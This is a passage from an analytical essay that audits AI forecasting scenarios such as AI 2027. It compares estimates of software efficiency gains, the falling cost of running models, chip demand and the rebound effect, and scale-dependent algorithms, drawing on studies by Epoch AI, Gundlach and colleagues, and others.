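The exponent β offers a clue about which case applies. It is about 0.37 in experiments that vary only the amount of data and keep the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 study's fit. The study's rate of progress in data efficiency is a yearly improvement divided by β, so if the experimental value is right, that rate is about nine times too high on a logarithmic scale. The same correction would reduce the study's headline figure from 3× a year to about 1.13×.

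Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and his colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data, but Ho still describes the objection as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. However, a rate as low as 1.13× a year is hard to reconcile with individual cases. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b are about five years apart and used about the same training compute, and Epoch AI infers from their scores that efficiency improved 2× to 5× a year. Over five years, 2× a year compounds to about 30×, while 1.13× a year compounds to less than 2×.

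The two studies that use model families avoid part of the problem, because they measure the effect of compute among models trained with nearly the same methods. But they have to assume that what holds for Llama and Qwen also holds for the most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which publish little about how they train them.

Lines at fixed capability have a different weakness, because each starts with the first model to reach a level, and that model may have used far more compute than it needed. Critics of Scher's analysis pointed to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, both reputed to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45 on the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later, apparently with much less compute. The line for this level therefore falls about 30,000× a year, even though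 training methods did not become far more efficient in that week.

When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. These outliers make the lines steeper, but they explain only a small part of the high estimates. Models missing from the data may also matter. If the training compute of OpenAI's o1 were public, o1 would probably be the first model in the data at Grok 3's level. If it used less compute than Grok 3, the line for that level should start lower and fall more slowly.

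Benchmarks also favor recent models. Developers can train for the tests that everyone reports, and questions from older benchmarks leak into training data. An index with many tests of tool use will make a 2023 model look worse than it was, because hardly anyone trained models for such tasks then. These effects make newer models appear to get more capability out of their compute than they would on work that nobody measures. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, because models do generalize to some extent from what developers train them on.

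The compute figures are also incomplete, because laboratories rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training, and most datasets therefore count only pre-training. Scher thinks post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he analyzed, so leaving it out would have little effect on them. The effect is larger for models such as Grok 4, which used a lot of compute for post-training. If pre-training a new model takes a tenth of the compute an older model needed, but post-training takes as much again, the real gain is 5×, not 10×.

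Reasoning models cause a similar problem after training. They score higher by generating long chains of intermediate steps, which saves their developers training compute but makes users pay for more inference. Qwen3-30B-A3B cost more to run on the same tests than the larger model it outperformed because it used many more tokens.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher estimates catch-up efficiency, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. This rate helps predict, for example, how soon a smaller company could match today's best model on a tenth of the budget. In a scenario about superintelligence, however, the leading company has to build a model better than any before it, so the relevant efficiency gain is how much more compute the old methods would need to match the new model.

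Nobody observes this second quantity directly. Learning how far GPT-4's methods would have to scale to match a 2026 model would require an enormously expensive training run with obsolete methods. Researchers instead train or collect families of smaller models and extrapolate. Measuring catch-up only requires looking up which models reached a given score and how much compute each used.

Catching up is likely to be faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower can train on the leader's outputs and knows that the capability is achievable, and often roughly how. The leader may also have been in a hurry and used more compute than necessary. None of this helps the company at the front, which has no better model to learn from.

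Still, the catch-up rate is not necessarily a strict upper limit. If adding compute to old methods brings sharply diminishing returns near the frontier, matching a new model with those methods could take a huge amount of compute, and better methods would save correspondingly more. Data on large training runs is too limited to settle this.

The estimates in the table differ in how well they suit a scenario. Ho, Denain and colleagues got 6× by tracking the most capable models at each date and subtracting the contribution of compute. Whitfill and colleagues got 3.5× in much the same way, using time horizons. Both figures are extrapolations, but they concern the frontier. When Ho, Denain and colleagues instead tracked the models with the best capability for their compute, their estimate rose to 9×. The estimates at fixed capability are higher still, with medians of 10× and 16×. An auditor choosing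 a rate for a scenario's leading company should therefore start closer to the range of 3× to 6× than to 60×, and keep the wide intervals.

On the capability scale, the best models gain about 0.55 points a year, and software progress accounts for about 0.30 of that. If training compute stayed fixed and software progress continued at the same pace, repeating the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take almost two years, whereas OpenAI released both models within a year.

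Catch-up rates are relevant to some parts of a scenario, such as a rival company or foreign government matching the leader within months using far fewer chips. This is fairly plausible if the rate is 16× a year, but much harder at 3× a year.

### Better data and uncounted teachers

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. But both are transformers, and the known design changes look too modest to account for a gain that large. Some methods may save more compute in larger training runs, which would explain part of the gap. A large part probably comes from data.

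Early language models trained on text scraped from the web with little selection. Developers now filter that text heavily, choose the mix of subjects, pay experts to write problems and solutions, and use existing models to generate synthetic data. They spend heavily on this work. Surge AI, which sells data to AI laboratories, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. The 2024 equation cannot separate better data from better algorithms, because more informative tokens and better ways of learning from them both raise β′.

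*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, attributes even more of the gain to data. Its author estimates that, excluding the transformer and a correction to the balance between model size and data, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably raised efficiency by less than 10× in total, or about 30% a year. The author has no experience training language models and presents the figure as a rough impression.

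The essay checks the 16× figure against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. A nanochat model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. The essay suggests that this reduction could come from cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), better use of the chips (2.5×) and better data (8×). Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, together by 40× in seven years, or 1.7× a year. This breakdown is a guess, and what happened at GPT-2's tiny scale may not apply to the largest models. Still, nanochat had seven years of progress and modern data to help it catch up with GPT-2, and the rate is far below 16×.

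Insiders may also count progress differently. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the gain from new ideas was about 4× a year, including better ways of running models on the hardware. The essay describes how this could count the same progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and delays in moving data between them cut the share of time they spend on useful work from 60% to 40%. When its engineers get the figure back to 60%, this looks like a 1.5× software gain inside the company. But an auditor who multiplies the number of chips by a constant rate of use has already counted that gain as hardware.

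Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, raises a more basic accounting problem. DistilBERT's apparent gain of more than thirty times leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, BERT. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, training DistilBERT took another 3, so the first model with this capability at DistilBERT's size required 103 units in total, slightly more than BERT alone.

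Distillation saves compute overall only when developers reuse the teacher. Ten such students and their teacher would take 130 units of compute, against 1,000 for ten separate models that each used as much as BERT, a 7.7× saving. With a hundred students, the saving would be 25×. Distillation therefore helps a company that produces many small models from one large one, or a follower with access to someone else's large model.

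Synthetic data can push the frontier forward, which distillation alone cannot, but it can also make efficiency gains look larger than they are. A laboratory can have its best model work on difficult problems for a long time, keep the correct solutions, and train the next model to reach them more quickly. Generating those solutions takes compute, sometimes a lot of it, which the usual estimates of training compute leave out. This work runs on physical chips, so an auditor should check that a scenario relying on synthetic data includes them.

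It is unclear how much distillation inflates the existing estimates. When Ho, Denain and colleagues included distilled models, which their main analysis leaves out, the estimate fell from 6× to 5× a year. If distillation explained most of the measured progress, including these models should have raised the estimate. But the comparison is weak, because including them also added a fourth model family to the calculation, and laboratories often don't disclose whether a model learned from another. Ho thinks there is some chance that even a frontier model, OpenAI's o3, learned partly from GPT-4.5.

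### What the interval does to a three-year scenario

Small differences in the yearly rate compound quickly. For a scenario that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute in three years, the table shows how much of this each rate of software progress would supply, and how fast physical training compute would have to grow to supply the rest. It includes the two frontier estimates, Ho's best guess, and the ends of his interval.

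| Software growth per year | Software growth over three years | Compute growth needed over three years | Compute growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 125× | 5× |
| 3.5× | 43× | 23× | 2.9× |
| 6× | 216× | 4.6× | 1.7× |
| 10× | 1,000× | none | none |
| 50× | 125,000× | none | none |

If training efficiency improves 2× a year, the scenario needs training compute to grow 5× a year, well above the 3.4× that Dean projects for the leading company's entire stock of chips. The physical audit would then be strong evidence against the scenario. At 3.5× a year, the scenario fits within Dean's projection but not within a more cautious one of 2×. At 6×, it fits within both. At 10×, the company could reach its target without adding chips, if software progress did not slow down as a result. At 50×, it could do so with less than a hundredth of today's training compute.

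The range from 8× to 125,000× treats the rate as unknown but constant. If each year's rate were an independent draw from Ho's interval, fast and slow years would partly cancel out, and the 80% interval for three years would shrink to roughly 60× to 16,000×. The wider range is safer to use because most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software has been improving, and an error in that number affects every year of the scenario in the same direction.

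## The falling cost of running models and the demand for chips

Training efficiency determines how soon a company can build a given model, and the cost of running the model determines how many copies it can then deploy. The company trains the model once, but each use takes about two operations per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. Developers can reduce the compute needed for each use by training a smaller model on more text, though this takes more compute than training a larger model of the same ability.

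Scenarios of automated research depend on AIs needing little computing power to run. In *AI 2027*, the leading company runs hundreds of thousands of AI researchers in 2027 on about 6% of its computing power. If each needed ten times as much, they would use about 60% and leave little for training and experiments.

### The price of a fixed capability

Outsiders can't see what a laboratory spends to run its models, so most researchers study prices. *The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 report for Epoch AI by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, estimates how fast the cost of a given level of performance is falling. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, it has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 each year.

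Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes the method Emberson and Roodman used. They took two mathematics benchmarks, a science benchmark, chess puzzles and a set called Mystery Game Puzzles, and for each score they looked for the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, counting the tokens used as well as the price per token. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% (adjusted for guessing) at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop. That is an extreme case, since a 13-fold drop per year would give only about a 47-fold drop over 18 months.

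Costs also fall faster for newer capabilities. On average, they fell 66% per quarter (about 75× a year) when a model had just reached a new score, and 32% per quarter (about 5× a year) two years later. This may be because the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up, though Emberson and Roodman did not test this. They warn that developers may train specifically for these benchmarks, that real users don't keep switching to the cheapest model, and that three years of data can't support exact figures.

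*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline using methods that statisticians developed for products such as computers. It combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 64 benchmarks to estimate how the average price per token changed at constant capability. That price fell about 40% a year, or 1.7×, between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last seven months of that period. Removing six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but reduced the estimated decline to 1.4× a year.

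Averaging over the whole market instead of following the cheapest model explains part of the gap between 1.7× and 13×, but it can't explain all of it. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above two capability thresholds, and those prices fell only 1.6× and 2.3× a year. His index measures price per token, so it misses any savings from models that need fewer tokens to reach an answer. His thresholds also represent capabilities that were already common in early 2025, and Emberson and Roodman found slower declines for older capabilities.

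A price per completed task would be a better comparison. Zhu reported one in August 2026 but withdrew the result in a revision because the data were consistent with either a rise or a fall. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to all earlier months. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so his index can't confirm or refute their 13× figure.

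### Why a price is not an efficiency

The price of a task is roughly a product of four terms:

price per task = tokens per task × operations per token × hardware cost per operation × markup

Only the first two terms measure the efficiency of the model. Cheaper chips and electricity lower the third, and competition lowers the fourth. A provider that goes from charging three times its costs to charging 1.5 times halves its price without reducing the computation. Competition has held prices down. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026. But markups can't keep shrinking for long, because income from customers also has to pay for training and experiments.

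List prices can also stay the same while costs fall. Zhu found that the price of a model already on sale fell only about 7% a year, and that almost all of the decline in price for a given level of capability came from new models entering the market. Computing hardware gets cheaper much faster than that, so the list price of an existing model is a poor guide to what it costs to run.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the terms. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available token prices between April 2024 and November 2025, then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed. Among models that offered a better score or a lower cost than any before them, that cost fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7× a year on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. They summarize the decline as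 5× to 10× a year.

Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to remove the effect of markups. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. The price declines were 4.6× and 4.7× a year. They then divided by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, which left 3.2× and 3.3× as their estimates of algorithmic progress. These estimates include better data and distillation as well as better designs.

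The estimate of 3× is less certain than the agreement between the two benchmarks suggests. The 90% intervals run from about 1.5× to 7× on one benchmark and from 1.4× to 8× on the other. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Among all open-weight models, not only those that improved on their predecessors, the estimated hardware-adjusted cost on GPQA Diamond did not fall, though the interval includes a decline of 1.7× a year. Markups can't explain that result, but it might have occurred because developers were optimizing for speed or other abilities.

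| Study | Price measured | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest model at each score, per question | From 2023 | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark, best models for their price | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | 5–10× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Same, open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | about 3× |
| Zhu | Average list price per token at constant capability | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 1.7× |

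An auditor who already counts chips should use the 3× figure, because the larger figures include hardware improvements that the count of H100-equivalents already covers. A company that runs its own AI researchers also gains nothing from a price war, because it doesn't pay another company's markup.

### The AI researchers in AI 2027

Dean estimates how many AI researchers the leading company could run in each quarter of 2027, and how fast they would run. He measures the hardware by memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read data from their memory. To produce a token, the chips must read the model's parameters and a cache of the text each copy is working on, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

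| | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second per copy | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Total output, million tokens per second | 69 | 116 | 180 | 258 |
| Memory bandwidth, in H100s | 800,000 | 1.2 million | 1.6 million | 2 million |
| Model size, in parameters | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 5 trillion | 2 trillion |

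Total output rises 3.7× from the first quarter to the fourth, while bandwidth rises 2.5×. Most of the growth in output therefore comes from hardware, and the remaining 1.5× has to come from software.

That 1.5× gain is modest for a model that shrinks to a fifth of its size, but it is consistent with Dean's technical assumptions. His 10-trillion-parameter model takes up 5 terabytes, and each copy's cache takes up about 0.025. If four of his inference chips run 300 copies together, they read 5 terabytes of parameters and 7.5 of cache for each step. They read 2,880 terabytes a second, so each copy gets 230 tokens a second, and 4,000 chips can run 300,000 copies, which matches his first-quarter figures. If the parameters shrink to 1 terabyte and the caches stay the same, the chips read 8.5 terabytes per step instead of 12.5, which makes them about 1.5× as productive. A smaller model would normally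 need smaller caches too, so Dean could have claimed a larger gain.

The company can also run fewer copies at a higher speed, but this greatly reduces total output. By Dean's estimate, 1,000 of these chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Each copy is 30 times faster in the second case, but total output is about 15 times lower. An auditor who knows only the number of AI researchers in a scenario therefore can't work out how much hardware they need.

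Dean's summary puts the end-of-2027 deployment at about a million copies, each producing 500 words a second, or 50 times human thinking speed. Even if every token were a whole word, that would be almost twice the output in his table.

The bandwidth itself is available. Two million H100s can read about 7 million terabytes a second. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's AI chips could read a total of 70 million terabytes a second by March 2026, and that total was growing 4.1× a year. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models at the same time. Dean's 600,000 copies are less than 2% of the lower figure.

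The cost depends more on his assumptions. He expects the company to have its own inference chip in 2027, with 200 times the bandwidth of an H100, at $600,000 each. The fourth quarter's researchers would need 10,000 of these chips, which would cost $6 billion. At his prices, the same bandwidth from Nvidia's 2027 chips would cost about $38 billion. An auditor can check this hardware claim, and a leading company could probably afford even the $38 billion.

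The auditor can't check the capability of each copy. In the scenario, the average model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion in about nine months, while the AI goes from superhuman coder to superintelligence. Dean attributes this to distillation and to algorithmic efficiency "exploding" as it approaches its limits. At constant capability, a fivefold reduction in nine months would be fast but not absurd. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3× a year would give 2.3× in that time, and the upper end of their intervals would give more than 4×. But the scenario requires this reduction on top of an enormous increase in capability. A 2-trillion-parameter model needs the same chips whether it is a mediocre programmer or a superintelligence, so the hardware figures would be the same even if the claimed capability were wrong.

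### Cheaper models and more chips

There is little precedent for the best model getting cheaper to run as it improves. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose between 3× and 18× a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. In their example of how both can happen, the price of inference falls 10×, but improving the score by 1% takes 100× as much inference, so the new record costs 10× as much as the old one. On GPQA Diamond, they associate roughly half of the measured progress with higher spending on inference. The estimates of rising cost rest on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the exact rates are unreliable.

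Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, disputes the conclusion that automation will soon become unaffordable. It argues that costs per task have risen because models now complete longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. Current frontier models cost about 3% as much as human labor at the task length where they succeed half the time, and this share has not increased. The argument is persuasive about affordability, but the longer tasks need just as many chips even if they are affordable, and a scenario about automated research consists mostly of long tasks.

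Total spending has grown along with the cost of the best models. Epoch AI calculates that investment in data centers, AI hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%. Alphabet alone plans capital spending of $195 to $205 billion for the year, according to Clubic's article on falling prices, *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*. Efficiency gains have made each chip more useful without reducing the number of chips companies want.

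Economists call this pattern the rebound effect. When a technology uses a resource more efficiently, its services become cheaper and people use more of them, which offsets some or all of the saving. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* and prices fall by the same factor, then

change in use = *g*^ε

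change in chips needed = *g*^(ε − 1)

If efficiency improves tenfold and the elasticity is 0.5, use rises 3.2× and the company needs about a third as many chips. If the elasticity is 1.5, use rises 32× and the company needs 3.2 times as many.

The growth in spending is consistent with an elasticity above 1 but doesn't prove that elasticity is that high. Better models raise demand at any price, and companies buy chips years before they know what customers will pay. AI agents also add to demand because they make many requests to complete one task. Clubic cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the inference cost of an agent-based process could grow more than fivefold by 2028 despite efficiency gains.

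A scenario could avoid the rebound if the company needed only a limited amount of AI labor. Dean comes close to assuming this by keeping the share of compute for running AI researchers at 6%, because additional researchers would have too few chips for their experiments. But the company in his forecast uses the chips for experiments instead, so the rebound occurs there. The experiments' share rises from 14% of about 7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2027 to 35% of 15 million at the end of the year, which is more than 5× as much compute.

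The company could also keep its best models from customers, so that outside demand would not compete for its chips. Dean forecasts that the share of compute that serves customers will fall from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027. But his forecast also relies on $140 billion of revenue in 2027 to cover $100 billion of computing costs. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* questions the related assumption that a company would train a digital researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies there. Most of the cloud providers' computing power serves customers, and each chip that runs an AI researcher instead earns nothing until the research pays off.

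The rebound matters least when software improves within months, because the stock of chips can't grow much in that time, however high demand rises. In that case, the company needs to have enough chips installed when the acceleration begins and to get far more useful research from each one than before, but its demand for chips doesn't need to fall.

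## Whether efficiency gains depend on larger training runs

Multiplying training compute by an efficiency gain gives a meaningful number only if the gain is the same for small and large training runs. This is true of some improvements, but others give far larger gains in large runs, so part of the apparent software gain comes from buying more chips. A scenario that holds training compute fixed can't include that part.

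### Parallel and steeper lines

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace the single gain with a function. Suppose a training run with an old method uses compute *C*. A new method gets the same result with

compute needed = *C* / *f*(*C*)

The function *f*(*C*) is the compute-equivalent gain at that scale.

With a given method, the part of the loss that training can remove falls roughly as *a* × *C*^(−α), where *a* and α are constants. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, this is a straight line, and α is its steepness. If the new method has constants *a*′ and α′, setting the two losses equal gives

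*f*(*C*) = (*a* / *a*′)^(1/α′) × *C*^(1 − α/α′)

When the two lines are parallel, α equals α′, so the exponent of *C* is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. When the new method's line is steeper, the gain grows with *C*. The table compares two hypothetical methods that both start with a gain of 4×. The second method's gain doubles each time the old method's compute grows tenfold.

| Old method's compute | New method with a parallel line | New method with a steeper line |
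|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.5×10¹⁹ (4× less) | 2.5×10¹⁹ (4× less) |
| 10²² FLOP | 2.5×10²¹ (4× less) | 6.3×10²⁰ (16× less) |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.5×10²³ (4× less) | 1.6×10²² (64× less) |

A researcher who tested both methods only at 10²⁰ FLOP could not tell them apart.

Most published rates of software progress assume that progress shifts the line relating capability to training compute without changing its slope. Ho and colleagues made this assumption in their 2025 estimate of 6× a year, but acknowledged in an appendix that the slope might change. To check, they would need to compare capability gains at several fixed compute budgets of very different sizes, which they left for future work.

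### Looking for 22,000×

The 2024 estimate of about 2.8× a year compounds to an efficiency gain of roughly 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, who also led the study of inference prices, and his colleagues tried to find the innovations responsible. They began with ablation experiments, in which they removed individual components from a transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The transformer had 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by modern standards.

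Most components made little difference. A newer activation function gave an efficiency gain of 1.17×, and a better encoding of word order gave 1.44×. Moving a normalization step earlier in each layer gave 1.87×, and the AdamW optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training, gave 1.67× over an older one. Common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

The gains also didn't multiply. Separate experiments on four changes made to the transformer since 2017 implied a combined gain of 3.55×, but together the changes gave only 1.33×. Removing one part from a system designed around it exaggerates what the part contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

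They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that dominated language modeling before 2017. The transformer needed 7.9× less compute. Other researchers have estimated gains of 2× from mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3× from data and about 1.6× from splitting text into better tokens. Multiplying all four gains gives about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

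The comparison was at a very small scale, though, with a transformer trained on about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes, and fitted a line to the best results at each level of compute. The transformer's line was steeper, with an exponent of 0.093 against the LSTM's 0.067, so its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 7.9× to 29× within the range they tested. They estimated an advantage of about 77× at the compute typical of notable models in 2017. A transformer without the four later changes had an exponent of 0.089, so those changes barely affected the slope.

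The other change that matters more at scale corrected earlier advice on how to use extra compute. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of it to make models larger, and much less to train them on more text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the older advice wastes. It gives 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3×10²² and about 46× at 10²⁵. The 46× figure is a strange kind of gain, because it comes from avoiding a mistake that developers stopped making years ago, yet it keeps growing as training runs get larger. It is also unclear how many developers ever followed the older advice.

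Gundlach and colleagues extend the lines to 1.3×10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, and reconstruct a total gain of 3,360×. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 352× and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7×, which multiply to about 1,300×, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributes 2.6×, including a 2× gain from mixture-of-experts models, a figure they took from the literature. Their total is smaller than 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, and they think the gap could reflect better data, innovations they missed, or errors in the slopes.

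For runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the estimated total efficiency gain is about 20×, less than the roughly 32× hardware gain that a decade of Moore's law would have brought. A university group that trains small models has therefore seen much slower software progress than OpenAI or Google.

### Progress compared with what?

If an efficiency gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer, assuming a constant 2× gain over it.

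*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a simpler example. Suppose transformers were *N* times more efficient than LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10*N* times more efficient at 2025 scale. If researchers had switched to transformers in 2018 and discovered nothing afterward, the usual method would still yield a 10× improvement over those seven years.

A forecaster who measures efficiency gains against a 2012 method could see the trend continue indefinitely as companies buy more chips, even if nobody improves on today's methods. But a company that wants to surpass its current model has to improve on the methods it already uses.

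### Small models and a long extrapolation

The experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results over about five orders of magnitude of compute to reach the scale of 2023, so small errors in slope become large errors in the result. When they varied the gap between the transformer's and LSTM's exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total in every version, but they all assume that the scaling lines stay straight.

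The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very few have done the same for LSTMs. More careful tuning at each size might have made the LSTM's line steeper. The reconstruction also relies on published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, leaves data out of the total, and doesn't cover post-training or anything discovered after 2023.

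Some of these omissions could make the paper understate how much scale matters. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) describes more than 300 training runs that compare mixture-of-experts models with ordinary ones. Its formula correctly predicted an efficiency gain of over 7× for a model with 17.5 billion parameters, compared with the constant 2× that Gundlach and colleagues assume. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites this paper and a second study in which the gain keeps growing with compute.

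Post-training is harder to assess because nobody has published a curve showing how its gains vary with scale. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produced today's reasoning models, can only reinforce successes the model already achieves some of the time, and a weak model has too few. Forethought thinks such methods probably work better at larger scales, but found no conclusive evidence.

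### Which innovations need scale

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), by a team at the University of Chicago, sorts individual innovations by whether their benefits depend on scale. A compute-independent innovation helps small models and continues to help larger ones. A compute-dependent innovation does little for small models, or even harms them, and is useful only at scale.

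Josephson and his colleagues read the published details of the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek families and looked for methods that carried over from one generation to the next. If only the largest models used a method, the researchers took that as a sign that it was compute-dependent. One such method is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of its text. Its inventors tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was rarely a problem, so its benefits weren't obvious until models grew.

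They then tested several methods on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, all of which they class as compute-independent, gave a combined gain of about 3.5×. Multi-query attention gave no gain. The full paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), reports that the compute-dependent methods either made no difference to the small model or made it slightly worse. Josephson estimates from the literature that compute-dependent innovations, above all the transformer, account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

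The experiments support a weaker claim than that, because the team tested one small model and the estimates of large gains at large scales come entirely from other people's work. FlashAttention also complicates the 3.5× figure. It makes training faster without reducing the number of operations, so an auditor who measures training in FLOP would not count it as an efficiency gain.

The two categories also don't correspond to a constant *f* and a growing one, because a method can help small models and help large ones even more. Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern for the transformer, which was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP. If a method helps a little in small runs, researchers can discover it with little compute and then measure how the gain changes with scale. They need either a large test run or a good theory to find a method that looks useless or harmful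 until the run is large.

Josephson's example of progress under hardware limits is DeepSeek-V3. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time, less than a tenth of the 31 million hours that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took on faster chips. DeepSeek relied on a more compact form of attention, lower-precision arithmetic and mixture-of-experts. Josephson considers its most important innovations compute-dependent, yet they worked in this smaller run. So even compute-dependent methods don't necessarily need compute to keep growing, as long as there is enough of it.

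### What a scenario with fixed compute can claim

This distinction applies to the takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, which holds training compute at about 2×10²⁸ FLOP. If the AI researchers discover a new method, the company gets the method's full gain at that scale, which could be large, but not the additional gain that past methods brought as later runs grew. A rate of software progress from a period of rapid hardware growth therefore doesn't apply unchanged to such a scenario.

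Aschenbrenner's five orders of magnitude of efficiency gains in one year have a similar problem. At the past rate, those gains would take a decade. Training compute grew about as fast as efficiency during the years used to measure that rate, and compute can't grow by a decade's worth in one year.

Forethought gives figures for how much this might matter. An earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper extended its lines to 2025, where, according to a summary by MIT FutureTech, the two scale-dependent changes made up 91% of the total efficiency gain. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400× for models that grew with the compute frontier (doubling about every 7 months), but only 155× for models held at 10¹⁸ FLOP (doubling about every 13 months). If the same ratio of doubling times applied to Aschenbrenner's decade, five orders of magnitude (100,000×) would shrink to about 2.7 (roughly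 500×). Even 500× may be too high, because most of the 155× came from the one-time switch to transformers.

Scenarios in which hardware keeps growing can use the historical rate more easily, but an auditor who lowers a scenario's hardware growth should lower its software growth too. Under Gundlach and colleagues' two exponents, a transformer's advantage over an LSTM becomes about 2.4 times larger with every tenfold increase in training compute. Cutting hardware by a factor of 10 would therefore cut effective compute, measured against LSTMs, by a factor of about 24. Nobody knows whether the advantage of future methods over today's will grow as quickly with compute, so the direction of this correction is more reliable than its size.

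### Davidson's reply

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) accepts that scale-dependent methods make such an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small. He argues that the size of the effect depends on how often a company updates its baseline. A company that compares this year's methods with last year's doesn't count an advantage over the LSTM that has grown for ten years.

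In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and on 3×10²⁵ in 2026, using improved methods. It calculates from its scaling curves that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is about 3.3×. To estimate the gain for a scenario with fixed compute, the company should instead train a model with the 2026 methods on the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5×.

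On a logarithmic scale, 2.5× is about three quarters of 3.3×. Applying this correction to Aschenbrenner's decade would leave 3.8 orders of magnitude, or about 6,000×, instead of the 500× from the longer comparison.

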